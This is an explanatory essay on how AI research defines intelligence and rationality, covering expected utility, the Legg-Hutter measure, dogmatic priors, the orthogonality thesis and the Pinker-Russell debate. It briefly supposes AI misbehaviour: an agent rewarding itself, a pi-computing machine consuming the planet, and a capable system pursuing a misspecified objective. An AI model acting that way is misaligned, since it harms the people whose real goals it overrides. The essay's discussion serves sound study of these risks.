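# Intelligence and Rationality in AI Design, and the Problem of Human Irrationality

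## What do "intelligent" and "rational" mean when said of a machine?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research and engineering that builds machines able to perceive, reason, learn and act. Its researchers have judged those machines by different standards. Some ask how closely a machine resembles a person. Some ask how well it reaches its goals, and in how many different situations. Others ask whether each of its decisions was the best one available, given what the machine knew and how much it could compute. In everyday speech, "intelligent" covers all of these, and "rational" is a near synonym. The two words have different meanings in the technical literature, and the difference matters most when discussing people, who are intelligent by almost any measure but still make many bad decisions. Building a machine that copies people is therefore a different goal from building one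 that decides well.

Much of the vocabulary comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, his co-author on the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A small decision can introduce most of these terms.

### One decision, with numbers

Suppose someone is about to leave the house, the chance of rain is 30%, and an umbrella stands by the door. This person is an agent as the textbook uses the word. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of its third edition, applies the term to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A robot with cameras and motors is an agent, and so is a program that receives keystrokes and writes files. Even a pocket calculator would qualify, though calling it an agent isn't very informative. The environment is the situation the agent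 acts in, including how that situation responds to the agent's actions. Here it is the street, the weather, and the fact that an open umbrella keeps the rain off.

To compare the options, the agent needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good that outcome is. Russell and Song, in *Decision Networks and VPI*, a lecture from Berkeley's AI course, use these:

| | Sun (70%) | Rain (30%) |
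|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 100 | 0 |
| Take the umbrella | 20 | 70 |

The 20 looks harsh. It is the utility of staying dry but feeling stupid, having carried an umbrella around in the sunshine.

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Taking it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35. So the rational choice is to leave it, even with a 30% chance of getting soaked.

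Suppose the agent checks the forecast first, and the forecast is bad. In the lecture's example, a bad forecast comes before 77% of rainy days and 17% of sunny ones. Bad forecasts therefore occur 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.7 × 0.17 = 35% of the time, and rain follows in 0.231 / 0.35, or 66%, of those cases. With the chance of rain now 66% instead of 30%, leaving the umbrella is worth 34 and taking it is worth 53. The agent should now take the umbrella because its information has changed, even though its preferences and the weather have not.

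A policy specifies what the agent does, or with what probability, in each situation it might meet. "Take the umbrella only if the forecast is bad" is the best policy in this example, with an expected utility of 76.4. An agent that never looks at the forecast can get at most 70, so looking adds 6.4. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, uses the same utilities with three possible forecasts (sunny, cloudy, rainy). With two choices for each forecast, there are eight policies. The best is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy, which has an expected utility of 77.

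### What "rational" does and does not demand

In the Berkeley example, the chance of rain is still 11% on a good forecast. An agent that leaves its umbrella at home on such a day and gets drenched is unlucky rather than irrational. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, steps into the road, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. Crossing was still the right decision, because rationality means maximising expected performance. Maximising actual performance would require knowing the future.

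This does not excuse ignorance that the agent could easily have avoided. A rational agent gathers information when it is worth the effort of getting it. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has no evidence of an oncoming truck, but looking is itself an action, and it has a high expected value for the same reason that the forecast was worth 6.4.

In *Intelligent Agents*, whether an agent is rational depends on four things: the measure of success, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it, and everything it has perceived so far. Changing any of them can change the answer. The chapter gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If each clean square earns a point at every time step, and clean squares stay clean, no other robot can expect to do better.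 If each move also loses a point, the same robot is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean. So "rational" always means rational relative to a particular goal and particular information, and arguments about whether a machine or person is rational are often about which goal to judge them by.

"Intelligent" is a broader word than "rational". Researchers who define intelligence by success usually mean the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, including ones the designer did not foresee. Making the right choice about the umbrella is only one good decision in one setting, and a thermostat does about as much. Many others have defined intelligence quite differently.

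### Four research programmes

*What Is AI?*, the opening section of the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, sorts the definitions by whether the standard is human performance or an ideal of doing the right thing, and by whether that standard applies to thought or behaviour. Each of the four combinations has had its own research programme.

The aim behind the Turing test is for a machine to act like a human. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to settle and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the simpler textbook version, a computer passes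 if the interrogator cannot tell whether the written answers come from a person or a machine. Both versions test how closely a machine resembles a human, so one that answered hard sums instantly and perfectly would fail.

Thinking like a human is a stricter goal, because a right answer does not count unless the program reaches it the way a person would. The usual example is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, described in 1961. They cared less about whether the program solved its problems than about whether the order and timing of its steps matched those of people working on the same problems. This line of work grew into cognitive science and, unlike the rest of AI, it needs experiments on people.

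The programme of thinking rationally starts from logic. Aristotle's syllogisms were patterns of argument that guarantee a true conclusion from true premises: Socrates is a man, all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. By 1965 programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. But *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook's third edition, points out that a few hundred facts can exhaust any computer that lacks guidance on which steps to try first. Logic also requires certain premises, which politics and warfare do not supply. Probability theory allows reasoning from uncertain premises, but even perfect reasoning with perfect probabilities does not by itself produce action.

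The umbrella example belongs to the approach called acting rationally. A rational agent acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. This definition does not specify how the agent chooses its action.

### Why Russell and Norvig chose rational action

*What Is AI?* gives two reasons. The first is that a theory of rational action is more general than a theory of correct inference, because inference is only one way to arrive at a good action. A person who touches a hot stove, for example, pulls back by reflex, which usually works better than deliberating first.

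The other reason is that rationality has a mathematical definition, so an engineer can work back from it to a design that provably meets it. Nobody can do this for human behaviour because there is no formula to work back from. The third edition describes human behaviour as adapted to one particular environment and defined by the sum total of what people happen to do.

A comparison with flight underlies both reasons. Engineers succeeded in building aircraft once they stopped copying birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics. Russell and Norvig remark that no aeronautics textbook sets out to build "machines that fly so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even other pigeons". In their account, AI researchers have likewise spent little effort on passing the Turing test because they would rather find the underlying principles.

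The comparison with aircraft is good up to a point. Before work on an aircraft begins, everybody knows roughly what success means, which is that it stays up and gets where it is going. The definition of rational action is exact only once somebody has supplied the utilities, and for most things people care about there is no table like the one for the umbrella. Russell and Norvig, who recognise this problem, use the term "standard model" for building machines to optimise an objective that people supply, and they find the same pattern in control theory, statistics, operations research and economics. They also think it is probably the wrong model in the long run. A self-driving car with the sole objective of safety would never leave the garage, and no one can say in advance exactly how much risk, or how much annoyance to other drivers, a quicker trip is worth. Always finding the best action also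 takes more computation than any real machine has, so Russell proposes a weaker standard called bounded optimality.

Contrasting "human" with "rational" can sound like an insult to humans. A footnote in *What Is AI?* explains that the contrast does not mean people are deranged, merely that "human decisions are not always mathematically perfect". The third edition made the point more lightly, noting that not all chess players are grandmasters and that not everyone gets an A on the exam. It also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues for a catalogue of systematic errors in human reasoning. This is a bigger concession than the chess and exam examples, which show only that people are imperfect, because a machine could learn to reproduce errors that lean the same way each time.

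### Where the idea of rational choice came from

The standard that Russell and Norvig adopted is much older than computers. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor takes healing as settled, asks what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, and so on back to something he can do at once. In another of Aristotle's examples, a man who needs a covering reasons that a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak and must make one, and the conclusion of his reasoning is the act of making it. The third edition's *Introduction* treats this kind of deliberation as an algorithm and notes that Newell and Simon implemented it some 2,300 years later in the General Problem Solver. The textbook uses the General Problem Solver as its example of human-like thinking, but the program also implements one of the oldest theories of rational action, which suggests that the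 four programmes were never isolated from one another.

Reasoning back from a goal does not help much when several actions might reach it, each with some chance of failure. Seventeenth-century mathematicians, including Pascal, Fermat and Arnauld, introduced probabilities and arrived at the rule of averaging the possible gains. Daniel Bernoulli objected to averaging money in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of a Latin paper from 1738. He imagined a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances, for an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The same sum does a different amount of good for each man, and Bernoulli called that good utility.

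Bernoulli then proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what its owner already has, so that dy = b dx/x, where x is the person's fortune, y the utility and b a constant. Summing these small gains gives a logarithmic curve, y = b log(x/a), where a is the fortune at the start, so every doubling of a fortune adds the same utility. A man with 1,000 ducats should value the lottery ticket at about 3,580 ducats, and buying it for 9,000 makes sense only for someone who owns more than 49,500. Bernoulli also concluded that even a fair bet leaves the players worse off. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on an even chance, each then holds a prospect worth √(50 × 150), or a little under 87 ducats, a loss of about 13.

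The formula also resolved an old puzzle, the St Petersburg gamble. In *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, Schmeidler and Wakker trace the concept of expected utility to this puzzle. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, and the prize is 2 dollars if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possible stopping point adds one dollar to the average prize (half of 2, a quarter of 4), so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. With logarithmic utility, the gamble has a finite and fairly modest value.

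Bernoulli's curve was a guess about human nature, and a critic could ask why anyone should average utilities at all. The answer that decision theorists now give came from Frank Ramsey in 1931 and from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They turned the problem round. They began with preferences, including preferences between lotteries, and asked only that these be consistent. In Russell and Song's lecture the conditions are:

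- Orderability: of any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Substitutability: if the agent is indifferent between A and B, swapping one for the other inside a lottery makes no difference to it.
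- Monotonicity: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers the lottery with the better chance of A.

For any agent that meets all five, there is a function U that gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers, and gives each lottery the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, p₁U(S₁) + … + pₙU(Sₙ). Such an agent chooses exactly as if it were maximising expected utility. The theorem also explains what a figure like the 70 in the umbrella table could mean. If a dry day with free hands is 100 and a soaking is 0, then 70 means that the agent is indifferent between walking through the rain under its umbrella and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the dry day and a 30% chance of the soaking.

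*Rational Decisions*, a set of slides on the textbook's utility chapter, gives the standard argument for accepting the transitivity condition. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that holds C, will pay a cent to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. It then has C again and is three cents poorer. A trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has nothing left. The argument is persuasive for transitivity but less so for the other conditions. For example, someone who cannot rank two careers violates the orderability condition, but it is not obvious that anyone can exploit that person for money.

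According to the slides, an agent can also be fully rational in this sense without representing a utility or a probability anywhere inside it, which is how the hand on the hot stove can qualify. The conditions also don't specify where preferences come from. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell observed that von Neumann and Morgenstern never discuss how an agent might rationally acquire its preferences. They assume them, as Aristotle assumed that the doctor wants to heal. Pinker replied that this allows for generosity as well as greed, since other people's happiness can enter a utility function. An agent that consistently preferred being soaked to being dry would also satisfy every condition on the list.

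## How does succeeding in many environments differ from deciding well on the information at hand?

Russell has defined intelligence several times in nearly the same words. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), a talk published on the website Edge, he called it "the ability to act successfully". He said correct thinking and quick learning matter because they help an agent choose actions that are likely to achieve its objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he called people and machines intelligent to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. On 18 February 2026, he said in New Delhi that intelligence is, very roughly, the ability to act successfully in one's own interest, according to the Indian news outlet Mint (2026).

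Russell does not draw a sharp line between intelligence and rationality. He often treats rationality as the formal definition of intelligence, and the two words differ in emphasis. In the 2017 talk he remarked that his definition already existed under other names: economists call it rationality, control theorists call it optimal control, and operations researchers speak of optimal policies. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats "an intelligent or rational action" as a single thing. He writes that when early AI researchers needed a notion of intelligence to build on, "the notion that won out was rationality".

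"Acting successfully" emphasizes actual results, while "actions that one can expect to succeed" emphasizes expected ones. One good decision is also little evidence of how an agent would perform in other environments, so Russell uses a separate term, general-purpose AI, for systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where people can.

In a 2020 conversation with Pinker, published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell suggested a way to develop machines that can succeed in many environments. Researchers could start with a problem where machines already decide better than people, such as the board game Go, and remove its simplifying features one by one. A Go player sees the whole board, knows every rule, chooses from a couple of hundred legal moves and finishes after a couple of hundred turns. A person has about 600 muscles, can move each of them perhaps ten times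 a second, and makes plans that last for years. Russell admitted that the idea of generality still needs work, since most definitions amount to saying that humans are general because they can do everything humans can do.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. "Rational" could mean deciding as a person would, reaching the best outcome, or reaching a good outcome as fast as possible. If it means reaching the best outcome, rationality is the same as success. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition distinguishes rationality from success because it judges a choice by what the agent knew.

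### One bet, and twenty banknotes

Suppose a stranger offers someone a bet with a 90% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 10% chance of winning 200. The expected gain is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 200 = −70 dollars. Utility follows money closely enough for sums this small that the rational choice is to decline. The person declines, but the stranger draws a ticket anyway and it wins. Declining was still right given what the person knew, just as crossing the Champs-Élysées was in the textbook's example.

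A single result is weak evidence about the quality of a decision, because this bad bet wins one time in ten. Repeated results are stronger evidence. Someone who takes the bet ten times comes out ahead only by winning at least four times, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Success and good decisions tend to go together over many trials, which is the main appeal of judging an agent by its results across many situations instead of one.

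Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the AI theorists who made the best-known attempt to turn that idea into mathematics, judge intelligence by expected success rather than by the outcome of a particular case. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets a note only by answering yes. After a few experiments, any sensible player says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that yes was still the intelligent answer, because intelligence means taking the actions that we would expect to be most likely to succeed.

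Legg and Hutter agree with Russell and Norvig about the single case but disagree about whose expectations to use. Russell and Norvig judge a choice by the agent's own information and prior beliefs. Legg and Hutter average an agent's results over many environments, using weights that the examiner fixes in advance, regardless of what the agent believes.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

They began by collecting some 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and distilled them into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula that expresses it is

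Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which the formula represents only by its policy, meaning what it does after each possible history.
- μ is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
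- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
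- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The restriction to computable environments excludes worlds that nobody could simulate even in principle, but it allows chance. A very short program can state the probabilities for a series of coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results.

The environments are weighted because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They use the example of an intelligence test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then 58. Both rules fit the evidence, so people who answer 10 are preferring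 the simpler one, whether or not they realise it.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity, meaning how hard they are to describe, regardless of how hard it is to do well in them. A very complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent did, so doing nothing would be a perfect strategy.

Legg and Hutter then rank some agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine can do nothing else. A crude learner scores higher. It records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random the other 10%. But it looks only one step ahead, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little reward on every turn, while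 climbing earns nothing on that turn and a much larger reward on the next. The learner therefore stays at the bottom except when a random action sends it up the ladder, whereas an agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter say they do not know how high a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, ranks highest. It starts with a degree of belief in every computable environment equal to that environment's weight in the formula. It updates those beliefs as evidence comes in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. When an agent's prior beliefs match the examiner's weights exactly, as AIXI's do, choosing the action with the best expected result on the available information is the same as getting the highest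 possible score. The two standards can differ only when the beliefs and the weights differ.

The score also does not depend on how an agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and he took this as proof that passing the test does not require intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that a table that could succeed across a huge range of environments would be just as useful as a clever program, and that they do not care which one they have.

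The measure is not a practical test, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that it is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out another problem, which is that the measure's weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score very well by excelling in simple environments while failing in complex ones. Even so, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still includes the definition among the leading candidates.

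### A careful reasoner that loses to a fixed rule

An agent can reason well and still score badly. Suppose a simplified test has three environments, and the examiner gives A a weight of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each.

| | A (weight 1/2) | B (weight 1/4) | C (weight 1/4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoner with bad prior beliefs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Fixed rule | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

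The careful reasoner starts out 90% sure that it is in A and plans accordingly. Given that belief, it expects a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. It expects the fixed rule to earn only 0.61, so it would be foolish to switch. The reasoner is therefore rational in the textbook's sense, even though it is less intelligent than the rule in Legg and Hutter's sense.

Being 90% sure of A may have been irrational in the first place, but expected utility theory does not show that it was. The theory takes prior beliefs as given, as it does preferences, and requires only that the agent handle them consistently. Calling the beliefs themselves irrational requires a separate account of which prior beliefs are sensible.

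The examiner also has to justify the weights. If A had a weight of 0.8, and B and C had 0.1 each, the careful reasoner would score 0.74 and the fixed rule 0.62. The careful reasoner overtakes the fixed rule once A's weight passes two thirds, although neither agent has changed.

### Who chooses the reference machine?

In the full measure, the weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. This expectation had some support, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a constant. For an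 agent that only predicts a sequence, the switch adds at most a limited number of mistakes.

Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent that acts has no such protection. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior. First they pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. Then they invent an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it, an outcome they call hell. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it gets most of the weight.

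An agent that starts with these beliefs never finds out that they are wrong, because while it obeys, the normal world and the threatening one produce exactly the same observations. With the constant in the proof set to 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it values any disobedient action at less than 0.01. It will therefore stick to the policy as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.01. Each step of this reasoning is correct, but if the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, the agent will be right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

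AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. For any policy that a computer could follow, including "do nothing", there is also a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective until somebody justifies a particular reference machine.

Nobody has found a way to identify natural machines. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to do so by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. Short translations may also offer little protection, since in the dogmatic example seven extra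 bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one.

These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. The proofs show that "a wide range of environments" contains a judgement about which environments matter, and that this judgement cannot be derived from computability theory. They leave open whether two sensible reference machines would give different results for any system that people have built.

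The two standards can also conflict in practice, because exploration that improves an agent's prospects across many environments can be a terrible decision in the one it is actually in. An agent with bad beliefs can correct them only by trying actions that look like mistakes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi include learning programs' random exploration among the apparently irrational behaviours that can raise an agent's reward. But an agent that explores enough to do well eventually in every computable environment must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

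### High test scores and poor reasoning

Psychologists draw a sharper contrast than Russell does, partly because many of them take intelligence to be what intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter reviewed these tests before proposing their own measure, and considered them among the most stable and reliable in psychology and good predictors of academic performance. One version of the Wechsler test for adults covers knowledge, arithmetic, vocabulary, short-term memory, picture completion and several similar skills, but none of these shows whether the test-taker would turn down a bet with an expected loss of 70 dollars.

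Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, built a theory around this omission. In 1993 he coined the word "dysrationalia" for the failure to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. His book *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) distinguishes the ability to carry out demanding reasoning from the disposition to notice when a situation calls for it. Tests measure the ability well but are less informative about the disposition, because the examiner has already told everyone that there is a problem to solve and that they should try hard, while outside the examination room people usually have to notice the problem themselves.

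The main evidence comes from a set of studies that Stanovich and Richard West published in 2008. They gave university students standard problems from research on biased judgement and compared the answers with the students' scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which correlates strongly with intelligence tests. High scorers were as likely as low scorers to show many of the biases, such as letting an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it or judging evidence less critically when it favoured their own side. In a further experiment, high scorers were less likely to make certain errors, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion was believable.

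This supports a partial separation between cognitive ability and rational thinking. University students cover a fairly narrow range of ability, which tends to hide correlations. On the broader test of rational thinking that Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published in 2016, people with higher cognitive ability did clearly better. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that a high test score does not guarantee good judgement, and that exceptions are common.

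Stanovich's definition of rationality is also more demanding than that of expected-utility theory, because it requires beliefs that fit the evidence. He could say that the careful reasoner in the three-environment example was not fully rational, which the textbook definition does not allow. His definition of intelligence is much narrower than Legg and Hutter's. Someone who solves every puzzle but gambles away the rent is highly intelligent by his definition, but would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts results.

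### Where the goals come from

None of these standards determines what an agent should want. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the reward, so each environment sets its own goal, and a high-scoring agent pursues whatever is rewarded. They concede that this is artificial, because the universe does not give out rewards, and that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system to interpret events. They are wary of letting the agent control that system, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

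The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known statement that reasoning does not supply goals. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he called reason the slave of the passions and claimed that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. In the 2020 conversation, Pinker explained that Hume meant people can use reason to work out how to get things, but cannot use it alone to determine which things to want. Pinker did not read Hume as telling people to act on every impulse.

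The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Under this definition the thesis is hard to deny, but it is also modest, because it concerns which combinations are possible and gives little indication of which ones engineers are likely to build.

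Pinker and Russell both accept that ability and goals are separate, but only Pinker finds this reassuring. He argued that humans are both clever and domineering because they evolved by competing with one another, and that a machine people design has no reason to inherit the urge to dominate. Russell replied that no serious researcher he knew of was worried about a will to dominate. He worries that a capable machine has no reason to share human goals either, and that people are bad at writing those goals down.

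Pinker and Russell then disagreed about the word "intelligent". Pinker argued that a machine which cured cancer by giving people tumours to experiment on would be "self-evidently unintelligent", since real intelligence includes avoiding such idiocy. Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving in whatever way we would wish. Building such a machine would be unobjectionable, but nobody knows how to do it. Russell has the stronger argument. Earlier in the same conversation, Pinker had said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", which implies that a machine can be very good at achieving the wrong goal.

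Pinker argued that reason is linked to goals through the need to persuade others. An agent can't persuade others by saying that only its own interests count, because everyone else can say the same with equal justification. Argument therefore pushes people towards impartiality, as in the Golden Rule. This probably explains part of how human morality develops. But the pressure comes from depending on other people, so it would be weakest for a machine that could achieve its goals without persuading anyone.

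The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also challenge the orthogonality thesis in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They examine a standard argument for existential risk from AI. Its first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the first premise requires general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. They find the second plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

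Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but it may matter less than they suppose. An agent that did superbly on Legg and Hutter's measure would be general in the sense that it could cope with almost any environment, but it would still take its goals from outside. That kind of generality might be enough to outmanoeuvre people. They can respond that an agent able to think about anything can think about its own goals. In the 2020 conversation, Russell raised a puzzle that makes this response less reassuring. An agent that gives itself a new objective can expect to fail at its present one, so it is unclear why its present objective would ever lead it to make the change. But people do change what they want as they grow up, as Russell went on to say, and no one has a good theory of when such a change is rational. The orthogonality thesis is consistent with all the mathematics of rational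 choice, but that mathematics was not designed to describe agents whose goals develop.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong objective

If ability and goals are separate, somebody has to supply the goals. In the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. In a 2022 essay, Russell calls this model a mistake, despite its achievements, and traces the mistake to a definition of intelligence that suits humans but not machines. People already have their own objectives, so a person who gets better at achieving objectives will usually be better off by their own standards. A machine has only the objective somebody gave it. If that objective differs from what people want, greater intelligence makes the machine better at producing something they don't want.

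Russell usually illustrates this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, even when he touched food. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the same warning about machines in 1960. After seeing a program by Arthur Samuel learn to play checkers better than Samuel could, he wrote that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the purpose they really desire. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that, given the innocent task of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, would convert the whole planet into computing equipment.

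When a system's objective is wrong, greater competence can make the outcome worse. Suppose a factory's control system has the objective of maximising output, x. The benefit to people is x − x²/100, because pollution grows with the square of output, but the designers left pollution out of the objective. A weak system that can reach an output of only 40 gives people a benefit of 24, close to the maximum of 25, so its designers would probably be pleased with it. A more capable system with the same objective reaches an output of 200, five times as much, and leaves people with a benefit of −200.

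Pinker objects that engineers don't build things this way. A car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, and sensible people test a system before putting it in charge of anything. Russell replied that adding goals doesn't solve the problem, because any list of goals still amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave something out. No one would think to list the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser will typically push whatever is left out to an extreme if doing so helps achieve the listed goals. Testing also has limits. Intel tested its Pentium chip on a vast number of calculations and still missed a fault in its division circuitry.

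Pinker is right that the cancer and pi stories depend on absurdly careless designers. Russell's best evidence is a more ordinary case, Facebook's use of clicks as an objective. He recalled an online argument in which Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, said that one would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell suggested the objective of getting users to click on things. LeCun answered that Facebook had given that up years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the incorrect objective. This is Russell's own account of a private quarrel, but it describes competent engineers making the mistake that Pinker thought too stupid to need a warning.

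Russell's tone has varied on how much harm this could do. In 2020 he did not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. In New Delhi in 2026, he was talking about extinction and pressing governments to impose strict safety requirements. His diagnosis had not changed. According to Mint, he told the audience that the problem comes from "a combination of misalignment and competence". Since hardly anyone wants less competent machines, he proposes to address misalignment by building machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

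## What can rationality demand of a machine with limited time and memory?

The umbrella calculation takes a few seconds, which expected utility theory ignores, but most decisions would take far longer to work out in full. In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so the theory requires them to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any attempt would lead to paradox.

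In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compare four standards of rationality for machines with limited time and memory: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality. For a standard to be useful, engineers must be able to build a machine that provably meets it, and people must care whether the machine does. Bounded optimality is the only one of the four that satisfies both conditions.

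### Three standards that fail at chess

A perfectly rational agent meets the textbook's standard, maximising expected utility, at every instant. In tournament chess, it would always make the move that maximises its expected points, and it would never run out of time. The obvious method is minimax, which follows every line of play to the end of the game and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Herbert Simon pointed out that this would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Perfect rationality would be desirable, but Russell and Subramanian conclude that no program on an ordinary computer can achieve it in chess.

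Calculative rationality requires an agent to eventually return the choice that would have been right when it started computing, but sets no time limit. A short chess program that searches every line to the end meets this standard, even though it may take 10^50 times too long.

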